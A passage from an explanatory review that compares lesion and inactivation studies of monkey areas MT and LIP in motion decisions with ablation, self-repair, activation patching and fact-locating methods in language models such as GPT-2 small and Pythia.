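So at least some of the choice signals in these areas do not reflect a local influence on the decision. Hou and colleagues consider the faster signal, which disappeared, consistent with such an influence. The evidence for this second claim is weaker, because fast fluctuations closely follow local spiking, and silencing the spikes would probably abolish the signal even if they had no effect on the choice.

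### Activity in LIP that climbs with the evidence

To choose a direction, a monkey has to turn the changing activity in MT into a single answer. A popular model keeps a running total of the difference in firing between neurons that prefer one direction and neurons that prefer the other. When the total reaches a limit, the monkey decides.

Suppose the cells for rightward motion fire 3 more spikes than the cells for leftward motion in the first tenth of a second, then 1 fewer, 2 more and 4 more in the next three tenths. The running total is 3, 2, 4 and 8. If the limit is 8, the monkey chooses "right" after four tenths of a second. With stronger motion, the total would climb faster and the monkey would decide sooner.

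LIP looked like a good place to find this total. Shadlen and Newsome (1996), in *Motion perception*, described the first recordings there during the random-dot task. In these experiments, researchers place one of the two targets, rather than the dots, in the neuron's response field, the region that the neuron represents when the monkey plans a saccade. While the monkey watches the dots, the neuron's firing rises if the motion favours that target and falls if it favours the other, and it changes more steeply when the motion is stronger.

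A neuron that accumulates evidence should fire this way. So would a neuron that receives the running total from another area that adds up the evidence, and so might one that prepares a saccade as the decision becomes more certain.

In *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) therefore stimulated groups of LIP neurons with overlapping response fields while monkeys judged the dots' motion and answered as soon as they were ready. The monkeys chose the target in that response field slightly more often. The current also changed their response times, by an amount consistent with a small change in the neurons' running total. Katz and colleagues do not consider this decisive, because current in LIP can activate areas that send signals to LIP or receive them from it, and because other explanations also fit the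 changes.

### Silencing MT and LIP in the same monkeys

Katz and colleagues recorded from both areas in two monkeys and then silenced each area with muscimol. Their display used small striped patches instead of dots, and the patches moved in seven pulses over about a second. In every session, the researchers used an electrode beside the injection site to confirm that the neurons had stopped firing.

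| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons used to measure choice probability | 90 | 96 |
| Mean choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with muscimol | 6 | 21 |
| Fall in sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

LIP activity predicted the monkeys' choices better than MT activity did, yet silencing LIP had no effect. The two choice probabilities are not quite comparable, however, because according to the paper's methods, the team counted MT spikes during the motion but LIP spikes in a 400-millisecond window that ended shortly before the saccade. LIP's choice probability of 0.70 may therefore partly reflect a movement that the monkey had already chosen. That would make the silencing result less surprising, but it would also weaken the case that LIP forms the decision.

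The drug did have an effect in LIP. When monkeys could freely choose between two remembered targets, silencing LIP made them choose the target on the side opposite the silenced area about 9% less often, and their saccades to that side became less accurate. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* also reports that LIP plays a role in free choices, and that this role depends largely on the kind of movement the monkey uses to respond.

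The intact hemisphere might have compensated for the silenced one. Katz and colleagues tested this in six more sessions by putting both targets on the side that the silenced LIP represents, and again found no clear impairment. The monkeys' performance also didn't change within or across sessions in a way that suggested compensation. They continued to give the early and late pulses the same weight, so they had not switched to a strategy that used only part of the display.

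### A larger injection and the first hundred trials

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, did find an effect on decisions. They first mapped the neurons in LIP that stay active before a saccade, then tried to silence most of them in one hemisphere. Three monkeys received muscimol, which the team estimates silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex as Katz and colleagues did. In the fourth monkey, a virus had given LIP neurons a receptor that silences them when the animal receives the drug clozapine. Two monkeys judged random dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

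In the first hundred trials after the first injection, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP less often than before. This bias gradually faded and had almost disappeared by trial 500, although the LIP neurons remained silent throughout. In the monkeys that received muscimol, it also became weaker from one session to the next. At the end of the sessions, two monkeys still preferred a piece of fruit on the unaffected side to an equal piece on the other, so they had compensated in the task they were practising but not in general.

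Fading could make a test miss the effect, but it can't by itself explain the null result of Katz and colleagues. Their sessions had a median of 409 trials and they looked for changes within sessions, so they should have seen a large bias at the beginning. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that Katz and colleagues' smaller injections left more of the relevant neurons working, which would make the initial bias weaker and the compensation faster. Consistent with this, Jeurissen and colleagues saw no effect on behaviour in a session where they injected only 8 microlitres instead of their usual 20. Katz and colleagues had injected 7.4 microlitres on average. But this was a single session, and it was that monkey's fourth, by which time the effect was already fading.

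A larger injection is also more likely to reach neighbouring areas. The results from the monkey given the virus make this less of a concern, because tissue examined after its death had the receptor only in the bank of the fold that contains LIP. Higher doses of clozapine also produced a larger bias in this monkey.

Jeurissen and colleagues offer another possible reason for the conflict. The striped patches in the earlier experiment were easy to see, so the monkeys may have had little need to add up evidence over time. If so, there is little reason to expect LIP to matter. However, silencing MT reduced the weight of all seven pulses about equally, which suggests that the monkeys had been using the whole display.

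Even if LIP does affect these decisions, it is unclear how. If it adds up evidence, we might expect a monkey to get worse at telling the directions apart without it. But Jeurissen and colleagues found mainly a bias against one side, and any loss of sensitivity varied between animals. A monkey would also show such a bias if the target on that side had merely become less attractive. They reply that silencing LIP in only one hemisphere should produce a bias, because LIP in the other hemisphere was intact and represents the evidence for and against both targets. Silencing LIP in both hemispheres would test this more directly.

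### What the LIP signal might be

The position of the stimulus may also matter. In most of these experiments, the silenced part of LIP represented a target rather than the motion. Katz and colleagues noted that putting the motion in the affected region might reveal a different contribution. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* (2025) describes work by Freedman and colleagues in which monkeys sorted moving dots into categories and answered with an arm movement. LIP neurons reflected the category even though no saccade was involved, and inactivation indicated that they help evaluate the stimulus.

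Other researchers have looked for the step that ends a decision. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) reports that silencing part of the superior colliculus on one side changed monkeys' choices and response times. In a model fitted to the data, the monkeys needed about 32% more accumulated evidence to choose the target on the side opposite the silenced area. This would fit with the colliculus detecting when a running total of evidence, such as the one in LIP, has reached its limit.

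Recent recordings have revealed more of what LIP represents. *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* (2025) analysed many LIP neurons together and found signals related to the monkey's confidence. *Nonlinear feedback modulation contributes to the optimization of flexible decision-making* (2025) used a task in which monkeys reported the direction of motion by choosing a coloured target whose position varied, and found that the saccade they chose affected how LIP neurons responded to the motion. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (2026) reports recordings from 3,566 LIP neurons in monkeys that made one saccade to report that they had decided and a second to report what they had decided. These recordings can separate signals that earlier tasks mixed together, but they can't show whether a decision depends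 on those signals.

Katz and colleagues think that the decision signals in LIP may be secondary, and could be feedback from areas that have computed the decision or a product of long training. They also allow that LIP may contribute to the decision, but that other areas working in parallel make it unnecessary in these tasks. Huk, Katz and Yates (2017), in *The Role of the Lateral Intraparietal Area*, add that the study of LIP and theories of decision-making have long shaped each other. If a theory has led researchers to look for accumulated evidence, they can easily interpret a climbing signal that way.

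Jeurissen and colleagues think that LIP is one part of a network that forms the decision, and that other parts can take over when LIP fails. They argue that an area can have a causal role in a decision without being necessary for it.

In the invented five-part circuit, LIP would be like C, the unread copy, on the first view, and like A, which has a reserve, on the second. Only stimulating A and C distinguished them. Stimulating LIP did change decisions, which favours the second view, but the current may have acted through other areas. The bias in the first hundred trials also favours the second view, if it came from losing evidence about the motion rather than from a general reluctance to look to one side.

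## Ablation in neural networks

In the LIP experiments, researchers could only estimate how much cortex the muscimol had silenced. Ablating part of an artificial network requires no such estimate, because the researcher chooses which part to ablate, such as an attention head. She runs the network on an input and, once it has computed the part's activation, replaces that activation with another value, which the later layers then use. She compares the output with the intact network's output and repeats this for many inputs.

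Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the importance of a part as

importance = average loss with the part ablated − average loss of the intact network.

The loss measures how far the network's predictions are from a target, so a larger difference means more damage. The target can be the correct answers or, as Li and Janson prefer, the intact network's own predictions.

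### What to put in the part's place

Many different replacements carry no information about the current input. If A(x) is the part's activation on input x, the common choices are:

- zero ablation, which replaces A(x) with 0
- mean ablation, which replaces A(x) with the average of A over a dataset
- resample ablation, which replaces A(x) with A(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random
- optimal ablation, which replaces A(x) with the constant that gives the lowest average loss.

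These can disagree about which part matters more. Suppose a network has two units, U and V, and outputs their sum. It receives four equally common inputs, for which U is 15, 15, 25 and 25, and V is 0, 16, 0 and 0. We measure damage as the average absolute change in the output.

| Replacement | Damage from ablating U | Damage from ablating V |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20 | 4 |
| Mean (20 for U, 4 for V) | 5 | 6 |
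| Value from a random input | 5 | 6 |
| Best constant (20 for U, 0 for V) | 5 | 4 |

Zero ablation makes U look five times as important as V. Mean and resample ablation rank V higher, and optimal ablation ranks U higher. U is never close to 0, so setting it to 0 mostly removes a constant that the output needs but that carries no information about the input. V is normally 0, so setting it to 0 is harmless, but its mean is 4, a value it never takes.

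Li and Janson argue that a replacement can do damage in two ways. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also "spoof" the later layers, by making them treat the input as a different one or by giving them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Every method in the table deletes all of the part's information, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond that of optimal ablation, which uses the best constant, to spoofing. They compared the methods on the attention heads and larger blocks of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. For the median part, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. On this account, most of the damage measured by the older methods was a side effect of the replacement. Optimal ablation may not remove spoofing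 completely either, because every value may convey some information to the later layers.

### Which problems of brain lesions remain

Ablation causes no bleeding, cuts no passing fibres and doesn't spread to neighbouring parts. It is also reversible, since the next run can start from the intact network. The network's weights stay fixed during the experiment, so nothing regrows and no other part slowly learns to take over.

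Redundancy and the disturbance of later parts remain problems. Spoofing is an off-target effect like the one in the zebra finches, but finches that had lost Nif recovered within days. A network with fixed weights never recovers, so ablating part of it is more like brief silencing than a permanent lesion. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that ablating a unit in a trained network tests a network that was trained with the unit present. To find out whether the network could do without the unit, a researcher would have to retrain it with the unit removed.

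Inferring what a part does from the effects of damaging it is no easier in a neural network. As with Gregory's radio, the remaining parts produce the faulty output. If ablating U lowers the output by 20, U may have computed something about the input or merely supplied a constant.

### Selective units

Neuroscientists often assume that a neuron which responds strongly to one kind of stimulus is important for recognizing it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested the corresponding assumption in three networks that classify images. They measured how selective each unit was with

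selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (sum of the two).

A unit that averages 8 on cats and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (8 − 2)/(8 + 2), or 0.6. Selectivity is 0 if a unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one.

They then ablated the units one at a time. In a network that recognized handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In a network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, so ablating less selective units tended to do more damage, mainly because of the early layers. In a much larger photo classifier, ablating highly selective units was no more harmful than ablating others.

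Morcos and colleagues used zero ablation because mean ablation did more damage in their tests, as it does for V in the example. Their networks set all negative activations to 0, so 0 was probably a common value for many units.

Other researchers soon qualified the result. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Amjad and others confirmed it for single units but found signs that selectivity helps when they ablated many units cumulatively. Redundancy may therefore have hidden the contribution of selective units. Overall accuracy can also hide damage. With a thousand classes, losing a unit could make a network fail completely on one class but lower its overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Zhou and others looked at the class that suffered most from each ablation. According to *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), they found a weak correlation between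 a unit's selectivity and this damage, about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant.

Leavitt and Morcos avoided the limits of ablation by training networks with a reward or penalty for selectivity. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that more selectivity made networks more robust to images altered to cause errors, while less selectivity made them more robust to natural disturbances. So selectivity can affect how a network behaves even if it doesn't predict the damage from removing one unit.

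### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small chose the next word in unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. They measured performance by the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. The intact model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

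Wang and colleagues explained this behaviour with a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that John has already appeared. Others use this signal to keep the name movers, the heads at the end of the circuit, from attending to John. The name movers then attend to Mary and copy her name to the output.

"Interpretability in the Wild" ablated an attention head by replacing its activation with a mean, because replacing it with zero had given noisy results. It averaged over similar sentences with three unrelated names, since the original sentences all repeat a name and their mean would have kept that information. It computed a separate mean for each sentence template to preserve the grammar.

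When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads that normally contribute little to the answer began to copy Mary's name. The researchers called these heads backup name movers. The backups seem to behave like B, the reserve in the invented five-part circuit. Two other heads, the negative name movers, make the model less likely to give the right name. A researcher who watched only the output would have underestimated the name movers and could have missed the backups. Wang and colleagues also ran tests of whether their circuit contained every head that the task uses, and it failed the hardest one.

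### Self-repair

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a philosophical account in which X directly causes Y if changing X can change Y while everything else stays fixed. An ordinary ablation doesn't keep everything else fixed, because later parts of the network respond to it. Suppose a head directly adds 3 to the difference between the two names. If later parts contribute 2 more when the head is removed, the difference falls by only 1. The head's direct effect is 3 and its total effect is 1.

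Researchers call this compensation self-repair. Monkeys took hundreds of trials to compensate for a silenced LIP, but a network can compensate within a single run, without learning. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) review the earlier findings in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. McGrath and others (2023) observed the effect between layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced part of it to LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size. They traced another part to neurons in late layers that normally counteract an earlier head and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

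Rescaling can repair some of the damage from ablation. In a simplified example, the stream (6, 8) has length 10, so rescaling it to length 1 turns the first number into 0.6. If a head supplied 3 of the 6, ablating that head leaves (3, 8), which has a length of about 8.5. Rescaling now turns the first number into about 0.35, rather than the 0.3 it would be if the network still divided by 10.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair does have one main explanation, and that the parts involved are not reserves. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in being true instead of false, or the reverse. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply removing this signal, the team varied its strength, λ. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, at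 λ = −1 it takes its value on the partner statement, and at λ = 0 it sits halfway between. They found that the contribution of a later part to the right verdict roughly follows a straight line,

contribution = b + γλ,

where b and γ are constants for that part and that kind of statement. Suppose b = 0.5 and γ = −1.5. In the intact network, the part contributes −1, so it opposes the right verdict. At λ = 0 it contributes 0.5. A researcher who compared only these two conditions might think that a reserve had switched on, although the part had followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call such a part a counterweight.

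Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later parts. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two strengths in between fairly well. This is evidence against a sudden switch, though they acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit too. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the task with the two names followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. At least some of the reported backup may therefore come from opposition that weakens when its target disappears. However, three of the heads did not fit, and the main experiments covered only one task and read the verdict from a single word.

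*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes both kinds of response in another small model, Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information, one by one, backup from other heads increased, and the heads that suppress copying weakened until they had almost stopped suppressing it. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup, so it must also depend on changes elsewhere in the network.

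Ablating only the suspected backup part can help show whether it is a pure reserve, like B, or a counterweight. Removing a pure reserve should have no effect, whereas removing a counterweight should make the right answer more likely.

### Ablating several parts together

The obvious remedy for redundancy is to ablate parts jointly. When Wang and colleagues ablated the block of artificial neurons (the MLP block) in any single layer of GPT-2 small after the first, the model still completed the sentences well. It could no longer do the task when they ablated all these blocks together.

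*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search for sets of attention heads whose joint removal made a chosen outcome more likely than not. Fifty of the 54 resulting lesions contained two or more heads, and removing any one of those heads alone did not produce the outcome. Across all 54 lesions, for 4,484 of the 4,600 heads, leaving that head intact was enough to undo the lesion's effect. This doesn't show that each head has a distinct role, because the search had pruned each set until dropping another head would make the lesion fail, which almost guaranteed that every remaining head would seem necessary.

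Joint ablation also disturbs the network more. A model that has lost eleven of its twelve MLP blocks would probably fail at most tasks, so we would learn little about any one task from seeing the model fail at it.

### Random controls and unrelated tasks

A researcher can check for general damage by ablating a random set of parts the same size as the chosen set, and by testing the network on tasks that shouldn't need the chosen parts. Li and Subramani (2026) did both in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five language models with two to four billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the task with the two names and school science questions.

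For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers scored the parts by their estimated effect on the answer and selected the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of its examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts, and once with single neurons from the MLP blocks. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. The table gives results for two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

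| | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's selected parts that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% (EAP-IG), 78.4% (RelP) | 3.9% (EAP-IG), 4.5% (RelP) |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit rather than another task's | 0.7 points (EAP-IG), 5.4 points (RelP) | 29.4 points (EAP-IG), 26.8 points (RelP) |

The circuits of heads and blocks were consistent from one example to the next. For most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating a random set with the same number of parts of each type. But ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage, because the circuits largely consisted of the same parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 parts, 14 of them MLP blocks. Such parts may resemble P in the five-part circuit, the supply needed for any response. Comparing a circuit with random parts can't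 show whether it is specific to its task, since most randomly chosen parts are less important to every task.

Addition was a partial exception. Ablating the parts of its circuit that were not in another task's circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and an average of 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks.

The neuron circuits were much more specific, but they left out most of the neurons that mattered on any particular example. For the task with the two names, ablating the neuron circuit did not change accuracy. Results also depended on the scoring method. For the same task, the head-and-block circuits found by the two methods had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical circuits. The EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Li and Subramani's conclusions held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation, so the choice of zero ablation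 probably does not explain the results.

An even stricter test checks that ablating the chosen parts barely changes the model's behavior on closely related inputs. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) looked for features that detect ungrammatical sentences. These features were directions that a separately trained network had extracted from the residual stream. They selected features that were more active on ungrammatical sentences than on nearly identical grammatical ones. If these features lower the probability of ungrammatical sentences, ablating them should make those sentences more probable than a random ablation of the same size does. It should also leave grammatical sentences almost unchanged and affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones.

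Across six models and 13 areas of grammar, the features often met the requirement about bad sentences. They met all three requirements with statistical significance in only one area of grammar and one model, GPT-2 small. If Hardy and Padó had used only a random control, they might have reported grammar detectors in every model. The ablations usually changed the probability of good sentences too, so most of the features probably have a more general role in processing sentences.

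### Artificial aphasias

Accuracy shows how much damage an ablation does but little about what kind. Neurologists have long used the errors of patients with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, to distinguish the operations involved in speech. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, applied this approach to five language models with about a billion parameters each. They lesioned weights rather than activations. Each lesion set 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero, in either the attention heads or the MLP block.

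The damaged models answered 20 prompts, such as requests to describe a scene or repeat a phrase. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 112,426 answers for 21 symptoms. It also scored 6,000 texts from people, most of whom had one of five types of aphasia, while the rest were healthy.

About 57% of answers after attention lesions had at least one symptom, compared with 59% after MLP lesions. The mix of symptoms differed more reliably. MLP lesions led to more answers that were vague, formulaic or off-topic, and attention lesions led to relatively more problems with fluency and word forms. The two symptom profiles differed by only 3.7 percentage points overall, but the difference recurred in all five models and remained when Roll and colleagues replaced weights with their mean instead of zero.

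Lesions in early layers did the most damage, and those in roughly the last 30% of layers had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues suggest that the models may do their most essential processing early. The pattern could also come from off-target effects, because damage in an early layer changes the input to every later layer. A model with seven billion parameters also showed redundancy. Lesioning a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, so the team had to damage several layers at once.

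Earlier studies had claimed that damaged language models reproduce types of human aphasia. Roll and colleagues found some resemblance when they looked for it, but the full profiles differed greatly. The scorer judged the meaning unclear in 45.2% of the human texts and 14.4% of the models' answers. Repetition loops appeared in 10.9% of the human texts and 43.4% of the models' answers. Some of this repetition came from making the models always output the most probable next word.

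Roll and colleagues warn that the symptom scores depend on the scorer. Human experts had checked Gemini's scoring on 561 texts, and the broad contrast between attention and MLP lesions also appeared when a different model or a set of simple rules scored the texts. But the results for individual symptoms changed. Roll and colleagues therefore treat each symptom as a description produced by a particular scoring method, and they do not claim that the models have aphasia. A symptom such as "phonemic paraphasia", in which a patient says a similar-sounding wrong word, may also mean little in a model that produces no sounds.

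## Activation patching and steering in neural networks

Ablation tests what a network does when one of its parts carries no information about the input. Activation patching instead gives the part information about a different input and tests whether the output changes to match. It needs two prompts that differ only in the property being studied. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a good model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The paper calls the first prompt clean and the second corrupted, though the second contains no errors.

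The procedure takes three runs.

1. In the clean run, she runs the network on the Eiffel Tower prompt and stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, she runs it on the Colosseum prompt and records the output.
3. In the patched run, she uses the Colosseum prompt again. When the network has computed the chosen part's activation, she overwrites it with the one from the clean run, and the later layers continue from there.

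She then measures how far the output has moved from Rome towards Paris. A common measure is the logit difference, here the score for Paris minus the score for Rome, put on a scale from the corrupted run to the clean run:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose a researcher measures a logit difference of 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after patching one MLP block. The recovery is (0.5 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 0.5, so patching this one activation restored half of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. A recovery of 0 means the patch didn't change the logit difference, and 1 means it restored the clean value completely. The researcher repeats the patched run for every part she wants to test.

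The choice of prompts determines which parts patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, suggest pairing the Colosseum prompt with its Italian translation to find the parts that track the language. Patching between prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden finds the parts that handle the particular leader, but not the parts that make the answer a country, because those do the same thing on both prompts. In the invented five-part circuit, patching would never detect P, the supply that the output always needs, because P is 1 for every input.

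### Copying in both directions

The researcher can also copy activations the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising and the original direction denoising. Denoising tests whether a part's clean activation is enough to restore the clean answer, while noising tests whether the clean answer depends on that activation.

These tests can find different parts, for example in two small circuits, an AND gate and an OR gate. Each has two inputs, A and B, which are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. The AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

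| Patch | Output of the AND gate | Output of the OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean A into the corrupted run | Stays at 0 | Rises to 1 |
| Corrupted A into the clean run | Falls to 0 | Stays at 1 |

The results for B are the same. In the AND gate, restoring a clean A cannot switch on the output while B is still 0, so denoising one input at a time misses both inputs, and noising finds both. In the OR gate, when one input is noised, the other keeps the output at 1, so noising misses both and denoising finds them. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the OR gate to backup heads, such as those Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, and the AND gate to an attention head that depends on an earlier one.

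Denoising can also make one part seem responsible for what several parts do together. In an example by Heimersheim and Nanda, a network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt is random words, copying in the neuron's clean activation restores the answer, because it already reflects what the head did. Noising shows that the answer also depends on the head and both words.

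Even when patching one part completely restores the answer, that part is sufficient only in combination with everything the two prompts have in common. A patch that turns "Rome" into "Paris" still relies on the rest of the network to detect that the sentence should be completed with a place. Fritsch and Hitzig's current depended on the dog's spinal cord and muscles in the same way.

### Patches and electrodes

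Patching resembles electrical stimulation because the researcher puts activity into a part and observes how the rest of the system responds. Unlike electrical current, a patch directly changes only the chosen part, and it inserts an activation that the network itself produced on another prompt.

This makes patching less likely to mislead about the reserve B in the five-part circuit. Driving B produces a response, but patching B from one input to the other does nothing, because B is 0 on both.

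Unlike electrical stimulation, a patch also removes the old activation, so it both ablates and stimulates. A change in the output may come from losing the old value or from gaining the new one. Patching in the activation for a landmark, for example, could raise the score for Paris or only remove the evidence for Rome.

The copied activation comes from a normal run of the network, but patching it in may put the network as a whole into a state that no single prompt would produce. One part now carries information about the Eiffel Tower while the others still carry information about the Colosseum.

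### How the corruption and the measure change the result

Instead of using a second prompt, researchers can add random noise to the embeddings of the important words, the vectors that represent those words at the start of the network. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with using a second prompt in which words were swapped. Across several tasks, they found that the two methods often identified different parts of the network as important.

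Zhang and Nanda looked more closely at the task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence about Mary and John. On clean prompts, the name movers, the heads that copy the answer, give an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. When the researchers swapped a name, these heads still worked, attending to the name that was now right. When they added noise, the heads split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the earlier heads that direct the name movers' attention recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (1.04) but only about half after noise (0.49). Noise seems to break the mechanism as well as remove the information, although the researchers call their evidence tentative.

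The results also depend on which words the researcher changes. Zhang and Nanda detected at most one of the three name movers when they replaced the second "John", but they found all three with almost every version of the method when they changed the first "John" and "Mary".

The choice of measure can also cause researchers to miss parts. Some heads in GPT-2 small work against the right answer, and patching one of them into the corrupted run should make that answer less probable. But after a swap, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here required a fall of about 0.027. One of the two opposing heads lowered the probability by only 0.022, so they missed it. They found both heads when they used the logit difference,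 which has no such floor.

Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer the logit difference, but warn that it can rise because a patch has damaged the network. In the landmark example, suppose a patch destroys all information about the landmark, so that Paris and Rome get equal scores. The logit difference rises from −3 to 0, a recovery of 3/7, or 0.43, although nothing about Paris has been restored. Looking at the two scores separately would reveal the error, since Rome's score would have fallen and Paris's would not have risen.

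### Estimating thousands of patches

Each patch requires another run, so testing every neuron in a large model is expensive. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from the two original runs and one backward pass, the calculation that gives the output's slope with respect to every activation. The estimated effect of a patch is

slope × (new activation − old activation).

For an activation made up of many numbers, the researcher adds up these products.

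Attribution patching assumes that the slope stays the same from the old activation to the new one. Suppose that the later layers square an activation, and that a patch changes it from 1 to 3. The output goes from 1 to 9, a true effect of 8. The slope at 1 is 2, and the activation changes by 2, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 2 × 2 = 4.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from curvature in the later layers' response rather than in the patched part itself. Earlier corrections used the part's own curvature, but the curvature across the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large and almost uncorrelated with it (correlation 0.04). In one experiment, correcting with the part's own curvature was worse than making no correction.

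Their method adds a correction to the first estimate, equal to half the network's curvature times the square of the change. In the example, the curvature and the change are both 2, so the correction is ½ × 2 × 4 = 4, which brings the estimate to the true value of 8. Dividing the size of the correction by the size of the first estimate gives a reliability score. The score here is 1 because the two are the same size, which is a warning that the first estimate may be unreliable. In the model Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad, so the score is better for choosing which parts to check than for rejecting estimates.

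On the task with two names, one GPT-2 attention head had the seventh-largest effect when the researchers actually patched it, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. With the correction, it ranked 12th. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Correction in five smaller steps |
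|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, two names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, two names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

In the second row, a single correction overshot badly because the change in activation was too large. The third row is more worrying because most of the error remained even after five steps. Researchers using attribution patching on factual recall should patch the top candidates directly before drawing conclusions about them.

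### Locating a fact and editing it

The best-known dispute about what patching locates also concerned factual recall. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which adds noise to the words for a subject and then restores clean activations to see which ones bring back the fact. For a prompt about the city where the Space Needle stands, one model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and noise reduces this to 0.001. On average over many facts, restoring MLP activations at the last word of the subject brought back the fact best in the early and middle layers.

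Meng and colleagues then developed ROME, which changes a fact by making a small edit to the weights of one MLP block. Their edits worked best at the last word of the subject and in the middle layers, which agreed with the tracing results. They took this as confirmation that those blocks store the facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the agreement between tracing and editing held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew and edited each one at several layers. If an edit works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work better in a layer where tracing finds more of that fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit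 success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, yet edits within that range could still change them.

One reason to be cautious is that ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, measures and models. They also designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite the noise. Tracing did predict success on this task, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

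Tracing finds where an activation can restore an answer on a given prompt. An edit has to override that answer but can do so by any route that works, so it can succeed in a layer that never stored the fact. Similarly, applying current to a dog's motor cortex can move a leg that the dog could move without that cortex.

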